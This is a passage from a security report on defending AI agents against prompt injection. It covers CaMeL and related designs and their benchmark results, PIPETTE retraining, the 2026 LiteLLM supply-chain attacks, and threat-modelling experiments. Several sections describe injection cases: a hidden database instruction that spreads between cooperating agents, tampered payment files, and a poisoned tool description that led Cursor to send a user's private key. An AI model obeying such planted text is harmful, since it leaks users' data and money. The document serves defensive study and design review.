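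If the line gives the supplier's address as Bob's new one, the reading model may well believe it, and the program would then try to send the budget to the supplier. The policy has to prevent this theft, because separating the two models doesn't. The supplier's address isn't on the list of people who may read the budget, so the interpreter refuses to send it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee as "control-flow integrity", meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL also applies its policies to every tool call.

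Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, the employee might ask the agent to send Bob the budget if the notes say it was approved, and a reminder otherwise. Whoever writes the notes can then choose which e-mail Bob gets, but they can't make the agent do something that isn't in the plan.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that the guarantee assumes the request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text reaches the planning model directly. Someone also has to classify each data source correctly, and the interpreter has to keep the records accurate as data moves through the program.

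Even then, the guarantee is weak if the plan itself lets untrusted data decide which tools the agent calls. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call every tool, depending on what the file said. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose the agent's actions without making it depart from its plan.

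### How many tasks it still completes

Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the agent operates simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with attacks hidden in places such as e-mails and files. After each run, ordinary code checks the outcome, for example whether money left the account.

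*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results: CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. The main drawback was the extra computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task required 2.82 times as much input to the model and 2.73 times as much output. A completion rate seven percentage points lower and a bill almost three times as large seem reasonable for an agent that handles money.

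Later tests make CaMeL's drawbacks look greater. Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks, while *SecureClaw* (2026) used all of AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (2026) used harder tasks in which the agent has to adapt as it goes, and *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with a small model.

| Test (without attacks unless stated) | Comparison | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, AgentDojo, under attack | 84% (no defence) | 77% |
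| He and colleagues, AgentDojo, Qwen3-4B | 62% (no defence) | 58% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 67% (CaMeL without policies) | 38% |
| *SecureClaw*, AgentDojo | 61% (SecureClaw's own design) | 30% |
| *AgentDyn*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | – | 0% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models, tasks and settings differ. Several of the researchers were also promoting a rival design. But the security results agree. None of the 629 attacks succeeded in the SecureClaw test, and no attack succeeded in the completed banking runs with policies switched on.

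The banking result is the most informative because it separates the effect of the policies from the rest of the design. The test had only 16 tasks, each attempted three times, but the policies reduced successful runs to 18 out of 48 with each of the two models tested. Some of these tasks require the agent to pay a bill described in an untrusted file, and the policies are meant to stop untrusted data from reaching the payment tool.

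CaMeL can ask the user to approve a blocked action, which would let it complete some of these tasks. But few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, so frequent requests for approval could bring back much of the risk.

Better models reduce CaMeL's harm to task success but don't eliminate it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without accounting for the substitution.

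### False content and leaks

CaMeL does not check whether the content of a permitted action is true. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of a supplier's offer, and the offer contains a hidden instruction for the reading model to leave out the cancellation fee. The summary would be misleading, but the agent would have done only what the plan allowed. Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm.

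False content can also cost the user money. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever bill is in a certain file, an attacker can replace the bill. Garby and colleagues report that this attack succeeded against CaMeL in the original tests and sometimes succeeded against their own system. To stop it, the agent would have to recognise that the bill was suspicious, and tracking where the data came from doesn't help with that.

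Data can also leak through a side channel, an indirect route that the interpreter doesn't track. Garby and colleagues give an example based on a problem that computer scientists have known about for decades. Suppose a program has to keep a bank balance secret, and it does the following:

1. Set A and B to "yes".
2. If the balance is above £10,000, set A to "no".
3. If A is still "yes", set B to "no".
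4. If B is still "yes", send an e-mail.

If the balance is £15,000, the second step changes A, and the interpreter marks A as secret. The program then skips the third step, so B stays "yes" and unmarked. The interpreter treats B as public and allows the e-mail. If the balance is £5,000, B becomes "no" and the program sends nothing. Anyone who can see whether the e-mail arrives learns whether the balance is above £10,000.

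An attacker can't normally write CaMeL's program, so this leak would require the planning model to write one with the same structure. Retries create another leak. CaMeL can try again after a policy blocks a program, but the interpreter doesn't track what the failure revealed. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 can identify one balance out of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

### Who writes the policies?

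A company that uses CaMeL has to decide which data may reach each tool and under what conditions. This applies least privilege in much finer detail than usual. For the e-mail tool, the company has to specify who may read each file and how to handle chat messages, calendar entries and web pages. The policies have to be strict enough to stop attacks without blocking useful work.

Policies can also be safe individually but not together. One might let the agent copy the budget into a project folder, while another lets it send anything in that folder to a contractor. *SoK* lists such combinations among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses.

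Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off in their simulated office experiments, partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. A company with hundreds of tools would probably have to do a lot of work to choose its policies.

Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT because CaMeL checks actions one at a time while the program runs. Suppose an agent helps a security team, and a rule says it may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team approves. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects the problem when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT checks the possible paths through the program before running it. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The check is deliberately conservative about loops, so it may reject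 some safe plans.

For their agent Randori, Garby and colleagues instead wrote a new programming language and a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks data correctly, which rules out leaks like the one through B. Before the agent reads any outside data, the planning model can also declare that certain untrusted data may be used for a certain action. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times by replacing a payment file.

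These declarations give up some security to make the agent more useful. When the researchers removed them in tests with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the share of completed runs fell from 75% to 62.5%. A reviewer can read the declarations to see where the designers made this tradeoff.

### Secure agents in an insecure team

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They told a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, and another sent the message. The database contained a hidden instruction to e-mail the details to an outside address.

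The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the coordinator as its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added the e-mail to its plan. No policies were in force, but each agent's plan followed the request it had received.

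The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions and data from tools. The receiving agent's planning model gets the instructions but not the data, and the interpreter stops the sender from putting tool data into the instructions.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with five models and 949 attacked runs for each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more attacks out of 4,745 than CaMeL in each agent, but they all exploited the same gap. An attacker who knew about it would presumably use it every time.

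Mohiuddin's attacks also crossed this trust boundary between agents. A reviewer can check whether any text from outside could end up in one agent's instructions to another.

### Six patterns a reviewer can propose

Few systems need all of CaMeL's components. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six simpler or related designs. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

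| Pattern | How it works | What the designers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests nobody anticipated, and any reasoning about the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | The freedom to change the plan, while attackers can still alter what an e-mail says |
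| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents, while a document can still lie about itself |
| Dual LLM | One model acts, and another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The acting model's view of the text, while the reading model can still return false content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps nobody can predict, while attackers can still alter content |
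| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer might have needed |

The choice depends on the agent's job. A customer service chatbot that only sends people to the right page can use the action selector and lose very little. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more if its queries are fixed in advance, because it can no longer look at the results and decide to run another query.

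A pattern may also protect less than its name suggests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Instructions in a malicious file could still cause the assistant to find confidential documents and move them to a public drive. The reviewer has to consider what an attacker could do with the permitted commands, including which files they apply to.

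For the expense assistant, a reviewer could propose map-reduce. One model would read each hotel bill and return only an amount, a currency and a date. Ordinary code would compare the amount with the limit and take the account number from the payroll records. The hotel could still overstate its bill, but it couldn't redirect the payment. With this design, the company would have to send unusual bills, such as one shared by two employees, to a payroll clerk.

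Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. A reviewer who accepts this should ask early which tasks the agent needs to do, because each task the owners drop makes a stricter design pattern more practical.

### Retraining the model instead

Designers can also keep the ordinary architecture and train the model to resist injections. PIPETTE, a system from He et al., does this in two stages. First, an attacking model learns to write injections and gets an extra reward when a successful one uses a new technique. The agent then trains on these attacks, learning to check whether incoming text contains instructions and whether each action it plans serves the user's request.

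The reward for new techniques addresses a problem He and colleagues found in earlier attack tools. PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks, and RL-Hammer's on 33%. But a Qwen3-4B model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack afterwards than one trained on RL-Hammer's. Under the worst of three new attacks, it failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think the likely reason is that the tools kept rewording a few tricks.

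They compared PIPETTE with CaMeL on AgentDojo, again with Qwen3-4B and using attacks written in advance:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44% | 62% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37% | 58% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 58% | 65% |

PIPETTE did better on all three measures and needs no extra components once the agent is in use. When attackers could revise their injections about 250 times, the most successful attack worked on four of 40 tasks with the retrained GPT-OSS-20B model, compared with 37 before retraining. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* reports that the researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

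But the table doesn't show that PIPETTE is safer against an attacker who keeps trying, because its protection depends on the model judging correctly every time. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% after 100. CaMeL's limits on the plan don't weaken with repeated attempts, because rewording an e-mail can't add a step to a program the planning model has already written.

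Hardly anyone has tested designs like CaMeL against attackers who study the defence and adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues regard this as the main gap in the evidence, because such attackers defeated most of 12 earlier defences more than 90% of the time. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. The result is encouraging, but they used only one fairly weak model and one type of attack.

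Retraining also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so a company that rents a model from a provider can't use PIPETTE, but it can still change the architecture. A company that runs its own model could do both by using a retrained model to read untrusted text inside CaMeL. That model would probably be better at ignoring instructions hidden in the meeting notes. But a line that gives the wrong address for Bob contains no instruction to ignore, so the policy would still have to stop the e-mail.

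## The two attacks on the LiteLLM library in 2026

In 2026 attackers twice put malicious code into LiteLLM, a library that many AI applications use. An attacker who gets malicious code into an agent through a library its developers installed doesn't need to fool a model. CaMeL's ability to refuse to send an e-mail, for example, depends on its interpreter doing what its developers wrote.

### One gateway with everybody's keys

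LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between applications and language models. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that LiteLLM supports about 140 model providers. Developers write every request in one format, and LiteLLM translates it for the chosen provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers can install LiteLLM as a library in their own program or run it as a server that a whole company shares.

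Suppose the company with the expense assistant wants to switch to a second provider whenever the first is down. LiteLLM can do this with a few lines of settings. Each provider accepts requests only with a secret key that identifies the paying customer, so LiteLLM needs both keys. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, organisations use the LiteLLM gateway to store the keys for every AI provider they work with. Anyone who steals those keys can run models at the company's expense.

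A library can usually access much more than it needs. Python runs a library as part of the program that uses it, with that program's permissions. If the developers keep the password for the payment tool in an environment variable (a named setting that the operating system passes to a program), LiteLLM can read that password.

### How a security scanner gave away the right to publish

LiteLLM's developers publish new versions on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install libraries. A build pipeline, a series of automated steps, tests and packages each version. In March 2026 one of these steps ran Trivy, a free scanner from the company Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. The attack went through the scanner:

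1. Attackers stole credentials from Aqua. The company replaced them over several days instead of all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the attackers could have used an old credential to steal the new ones.
2. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's pipeline installed it automatically. The scanner could read the pipeline's environment variables, which included the credentials for publishing on PyPI.
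4. On 24 March TeamPCP used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.
5. These versions collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three contributing factors. The pipeline's steps all shared one environment, the publishing credentials were permanent, and the pipeline accepted whatever version of Trivy it was given. A reviewer could have found all three in the pipeline's settings without predicting an attack on Trivy. Asking why a scanner could read the publishing credentials would have been enough.

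The malware was discovered partly because it had a bug. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that version 1.82.8 ran its malware whenever Python started. The malware then started Python again, which ran another copy, and so on until researcher Callum McMahon's computer ran out of memory. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI for longer than 40 minutes.

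### Pinned versions and dependencies of dependencies

Some of the people who installed the malware had probably never chosen LiteLLM. A dependency is outside software that a system needs to run or be built, and dependencies can have their own dependencies. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists CrewAI, DSPy and MLflow among the tools that depend on LiteLLM. If the expense assistant's developers install CrewAI, they get LiteLLM as well.

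The version of LiteLLM that developers get depends on their instructions to the installer. If they ask only for "litellm", the installer normally picks the newest version, which for a while on 24 March was malicious. If they pin the version by asking for exactly 1.82.6, they get that one every time.

Automated builds make pinning more important. A company that rebuilt its software once a day, at a random time, had about a 3% chance (40 / 1,440) of doing so during the 40 minutes in March, while one that rebuilt every hour had a 67% chance (40 / 60).

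Developers have to pin the whole tree of dependencies, because a pinned version of CrewAI could still bring in the newest LiteLLM. They also have to pin to something that can't change. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that TeamPCP altered 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub. A project that had pinned one of those labels got the malicious scanner anyway. Pinning to a hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, avoids this problem because a changed file has a different hash.

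But pinning an old version also leaves its security flaws in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. The security company Check Point found two flaws that affect every version before 1.83.9, one of which lets any user of a shared gateway take it over. A company that pinned 1.82.6 to avoid the malware and never updated would still have both flaws.

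Dholakia and Jaff planned to wait for a while before upgrading any package in their own pipeline. LiteLLM's users would have avoided both attacks by waiting three days to upgrade, since the malicious versions disappeared from PyPI within hours. Waiting works partly because other people don't wait, and it delays urgent fixes unless someone makes an exception for them.

The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container images, which package the gateway with everything it needs to run. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these images used pinned dependencies and did not rely on the malicious PyPI packages. Luck also played a part, because the credentials for publishing the images were in the same environment as those for PyPI, and pinning would not have stopped TeamPCP from using them to publish a malicious image.

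### October's attack began with a key from May

LiteLLM published its root-cause analysis of the second attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), two days after the malicious release. The analysis replaced an earlier explanation that attributed the attack to stolen log files. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes much of the analysis.

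On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a settings file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of the company's experimental platform for running AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and marked its keys for revocation, but the master key was not revoked. It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the platform.

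The agents on the platform used an unrestricted access token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub account to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The attacker copied the token and gained control of all the company's repositories, then changed some automated workflows to steal the tokens of two engineers.

On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the release workflow recorded its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". The release, version 1.107.0, contained malware that ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

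### Why the redesigned release process didn't stop it

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and started signing its images. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release. These measures made sense against an attacker who steals a publishing credential and uploads a file from outside. But in October, the attacker had LiteLLM's own pipeline build, sign and publish the malware.

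A signature confirms which pipeline produced a file, but the pipeline will also sign malicious code if someone configures it to build from the wrong source. An automatic check could have rejected the source's name because of the extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss.

The laptop rule might have helped, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week so two engineers could release daily bug fixes. The new rule required two engineers' accounts, and one attacker had tokens for both. The owner's token had led to the engineers' tokens, and it also let the attacker turn off the protection against unauthorised code changes. The controls therefore weren't very independent, although LiteLLM stressed in its first report that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

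It is unclear whether the original rule would have prevented the attack. The attacker had the owner's token for 11 days before the release, so the laptop may have blocked them until the team relaxed the rule. But they also needed time to steal the other tokens, and an owner might have been able to remove the rule anyway.

A more basic problem was that the new pipeline could be changed from outside. LiteLLM announced the pipeline on 30 March and opened an agent platform for public preview on 8 May, so the people who redesigned the pipeline may not have considered the platform. A review of a release process has to cover everything that can change the process, and it has to be repeated when the company connects a new component.

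A design reviewer could have asked why an agent that only proposes changes needed an owner's token. With a narrower token, the attacker could still have proposed malicious code, but an engineer could have rejected it. The reviewer couldn't have predicted that someone would forget to revoke a key, but they could have asked for keys that expire automatically.

### How many victims were there?

| | March | October |
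|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | 1 hour 44 minutes (Help Net Security) |
| Official container images | Not affected (LiteLLM) | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes (Help Net Security) |
| Downloads | – | About 49,000 (Wiz) |
| Victims | 2,488 corporate domains (Hudson Rock), or close to 2,500 organisations (CloudSEK) | No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach |

The victim figures for March are reconstructions by two security companies, Hudson Rock and CloudSEK, which each examined about 434,000 stolen files and tried to work out whose they were. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 sets of data from build machines to the 2,488 domains it identified, or about 48 per domain, so the number of files is a poor guide to the number of victims. SC Media's *LiteLLM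 supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports a similar figure, over 430,000, as the number of pipelines, but one pipeline could have left several files.

CloudSEK says its estimate counts exposed organisations, not confirmed breaches. Both companies may also have missed some victims, because many files contain passwords but nothing that identifies their owner. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several of the organisations that the data is real.

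Beaumont also found that LiteLLM was not the only company to leave stolen keys active. A large American technology company told Beaumont that it had long since replaced its stolen credentials, but nearly all of them still worked when Beaumont checked in August, according to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026).

The security company Wiz cited public PyPI statistics for the October figure of 49,000 downloads. Automated builds can download the same package many times, so there could be far fewer victims than downloads. But *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run.

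### Five questions about any third-party part

The threat-modelling methods in the customer e-mail study missed supply-chain risks. A reviewer can make up for some of this by asking five questions about each outside part. For LiteLLM in the expense assistant, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer for LiteLLM | What the designers could do |
|---|---|---|
| What can it reach? | The model keys, the payment password and any address on the internet | Run it as a separate service that has only the model keys and can contact only the chosen providers |
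| Who can change it? | Anyone who can publish a LiteLLM release | Pin the version and its hash, and wait a few days before upgrading |
| What else does it bring in? | Its dependencies and theirs | List the whole tree and remove features that need extra packages |
| How would the company replace it? | Slowly, if every part of the assistant calls it directly | Put all the calls to it in one small module |
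| What fails if it turns hostile? | An attacker could take money, run up model bills and read employees' claims | Limit the spending on each key, and practise replacing all the keys quickly |

The last question works like the Microsoft red team's advice about models that read untrusted input. The reviewer can see that LiteLLM shouldn't have the payment password without estimating how likely an attack on it is. If LiteLLM ran in a separate service, a malicious version could still read the hotel bills and misuse the model keys, but it couldn't pay anyone.

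Restricting the addresses LiteLLM could contact would have blocked the direct route to the attackers' servers in both attacks. The data could still have reached them if a permitted address forwarded it, as the Teams service did for Copilot.

The reviewer should also ask these questions about the company's build pipeline. Trivy was a third-party component too, though it never ran in the finished product. Hudson Rock's archive came largely from build machines. Isolating LiteLLM in the finished assistant does not protect a build machine that holds the company's publishing credentials.

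### A tool description that misled an agent

Agents add a risk that these precautions may not cover. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it with a tool that adds two numbers. An agent decides how to use a tool by reading its description, which the tool's developer writes. This tool's description included instructions to read a private login key and a settings file on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as a "sidenote". The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. The user had to approve the use of the tool, but the approval window didn't show everything Cursor was sending.

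Ordinary software checks look for malicious code, known vulnerabilities or altered files. Here the code could only add the numbers and keep the note. The harmful part was a few sentences of English, which have no effect until a model reads them.

In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs used a tool that at first offered a harmless fact of the day. After the user had approved it, the tool switched to a new description that made the agent send the user's messages to an attacker through a separate, trustworthy WhatsApp tool. Pinning helps only if it covers the description as well as the code, and a company that connects to a tool on someone else's server may not be able to pin the code at all.

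The demonstrations don't show how often current models would follow such text. But they matter even for a strict design like CaMeL, because its planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a malicious description could influence the plan. The reviewer therefore has to ask what text each external component gives the model and who can change that text later.

### Would it be safer to write the code yourself?

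A company that used only one model from one provider could replace LiteLLM with perhaps 50 lines of its own code. LiteLLM itself benefited from a similar choice when attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's library for its models in May 2026. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that library. It still depends on other people's code, though, because it sends those requests with a general-purpose web library.

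The case for using a popular library is that more people inspect it. Check Point found ordinary mistakes in LiteLLM, such as missing permission checks, and LiteLLM fixed them. A company's own gateway might contain the same mistakes, and no outside researcher would look for them. The company would also have to keep up with every provider's changes. In July, LiteLLM mishandled a poorly documented change in how Claude models use system messages, and the customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day for the same work. A small in-house team could easily make a similar mistake and take longer to notice it.

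Public inspection helped less against the two attacks because neither malicious release matched LiteLLM's public source code. Someone could have read all the source on GitHub and found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, warns about such mismatches. People who examined the published packages found the malware, but only after others had installed it.

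The choice therefore depends on how much of the library a company would use. If the expense assistant needs one provider and a backup, the company should probably write that code itself. A company with 20 providers, hundreds of users and a budget for each department would have to rebuild much of LiteLLM, so it would do better to run LiteLLM as an isolated service. The decision is easier for the assistant's PDF library. PDF is a complicated format and few companies could write a safer reader, so the company should use an existing library and isolate it.

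## Experiments on how many threats reviewers find

In most of the cases so far, people already knew about a flaw when they judged whether a reviewer could have found it. Experiments avoid this problem. Researchers give reviewers a description of a system and check the threats they report against a list the reviewers haven't seen.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how many threats reviewers found using STRIDE. The participants were 57 master's students in computer science. In the first two years, 41 of them formed ten teams and reviewed a system that helps a news publisher produce and sell digital editions. The teams had 50 pages of documentation and STRIDE's catalogue of typical threats. Two of the researchers compiled a reference list of about 60 threats by deciding which ones in the catalogue applied to this system.

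One team reported 28 threats, of which 22 were correct and six were wrong. It missed another 38. Two measures describe this result:

- Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, here 22 / 28 = 79%.
- Recall is the share of real threats that the team reported, here 22 / 60 = 37%.

This team was close to the average of 81% precision and 36% recall. The best team found 53 threats and missed two, while the worst found eight and missed 52. Half the teams found a quarter of the threats or less.

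Teams that worked longer didn't find more threats, so lack of time doesn't explain the misses. The researchers looked for threats that everyone had missed and found none. They thought the catalogue, which has 20 entries for denial of service alone, had overwhelmed the students. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder found more of them, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that a review is complete.

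In the third year, 16 students reviewed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Precision was 76% and recall 31%, so the low recall wasn't limited to a system without any security.

The reference list is also a limitation, because a threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's catalogue. Reporting a real flaw outside the catalogue would have lowered a team's precision. The students found 36% of the threats that STRIDE covers, but probably a smaller share of everything that could go wrong.

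### One element or one interaction at a time

Reviewers can use a variant called STRIDE-per-interaction to examine each exchange between two elements of the diagram, such as a command passing between a home's control unit and its heating, rather than one element at a time. This might reveal more threats.

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of the two versions. The original had 110 students in teams of three to five, and the replication had 45, nearly all in pairs. Both groups reviewed a home monitoring system that warns the owner of smoke and other dangers. For the replication, the researchers merged the original study's reference lists into one.

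| | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |
| Correct threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Neither study found a significant difference in precision or speed between the two versions, and the slight advantage switched from one version to the other between studies. The original study found a significant difference only in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

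The lower precision in the replication may partly reflect strict marking. A threat counted as false if the students left out its description or the assumptions behind it. One pair of students listed 70 threats and got credit for 7.

### Two expert teams and a vehicle

Professionals might do much better than students. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed seven people from the automotive industry, six of them experienced in threat analysis. The participants reviewed a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, and a team of four used eSTRIDE, in which reviewers first decide which assets matter most and then concentrate on threats to those. Each team had up to six hours.

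The STRIDE team reported 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team 13, and neither reported any that were clearly wrong, so both had a precision of 100%. This excludes 15 threats that the STRIDE team described too vaguely to judge, such as "The phone can be hacked." If these counted as false, as they probably would have in the replication with students, the team's precision would be 44%.

The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the other team found. This is promising for reviews with little time, but only one team used each method, so the difference may come from the people on the teams rather than the methods.

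There was no reference list, so nobody could calculate recall directly, but the overlap between the teams allows a rough estimate. Six threats appeared in both reports, which means the eSTRIDE team found half of the STRIDE team's 12. If it also found half of all the threats in the system, its 13 imply a total of 26. Together the teams found 19 different threats, so about seven would remain. (Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by seeing how many marked animals they catch again.)

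This estimate could be too low or too high. If teams tend to notice the same things, their findings overlap more, which lowers the estimate. But the team using eSTRIDE was supposed to skip less important parts of the system, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

The experts weren't faster than the students, either. The STRIDE team found one correct threat per person-hour and the eSTRIDE team about 0.65, while the pairs in the replication found between 1.2 and 1.8. Scandariato and colleagues' students also found 1.8, or 0.9 if the time they spent writing up the threats is counted. A company could therefore budget roughly one person-hour for each correct threat, though twice the hours may not produce twice the threats.

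### STPA against two older methods

Google's engineers found flaws with STPA but couldn't say how many of them another method would have missed. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. In fault tree analysis, the reviewer starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the reviewer starts with each component and asks how it could fail and what would follow.

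The 21 participants, all students, worked in three groups of seven. They reviewed a controller for train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, and wrote safety requirements for the software. One requirement might be that the doors stay closed while the train is moving.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
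|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, but their reference list contains only what the groups reported, so it omits any requirement that every group missed. The three shares also add up to 100%, which suggests the researchers counted a requirement again when a second method produced it, unless no two methods produced the same one. The 44% is therefore STPA's share of the output, and it is little evidence of how many requirements the students missed.

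STPA still produced the most requirements and the widest variety. The variety may matter more, because the types included missing feedback, the problem behind Google's quota outage. But part of STPA's lead came from extra time. It produced 36% more requirements than FMEA in total, but only about 10% more per minute. The measures also don't penalise wrong requirements, so a group could have scored higher by writing down anything that came to mind.

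### Would a second or third team find the rest?

If one team finds only 36% of the threats, an obvious remedy is to ask another team. If each team misses 64% and their misses are independent, two teams both miss 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the threats and together find 59%. Under the same assumption, three teams find 74%.

This is probably too optimistic, because some threats are harder to find than others. Suppose each team finds 64% of the easier half of the threats and only 8% of the harder half. The average is still 36%, but additional teams mostly find the easy ones again:

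| Number of teams | Recall if all threats are equally hard | Recall if half are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 51% |
| 3 | 74% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 78% |

Students who take the same course can find the same threats hard to spot, because they learn the same examples and use the same catalogue. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) cites earlier findings that non-experts report many threats of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while experts cover the six STRIDE categories more evenly. A third student team would therefore spend much of its time on categories the first two had already searched. A safety engineer who uses STPA, or a payroll clerk who knows how people really claim expenses, might add more.

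### Help from a diagram or a chatbot

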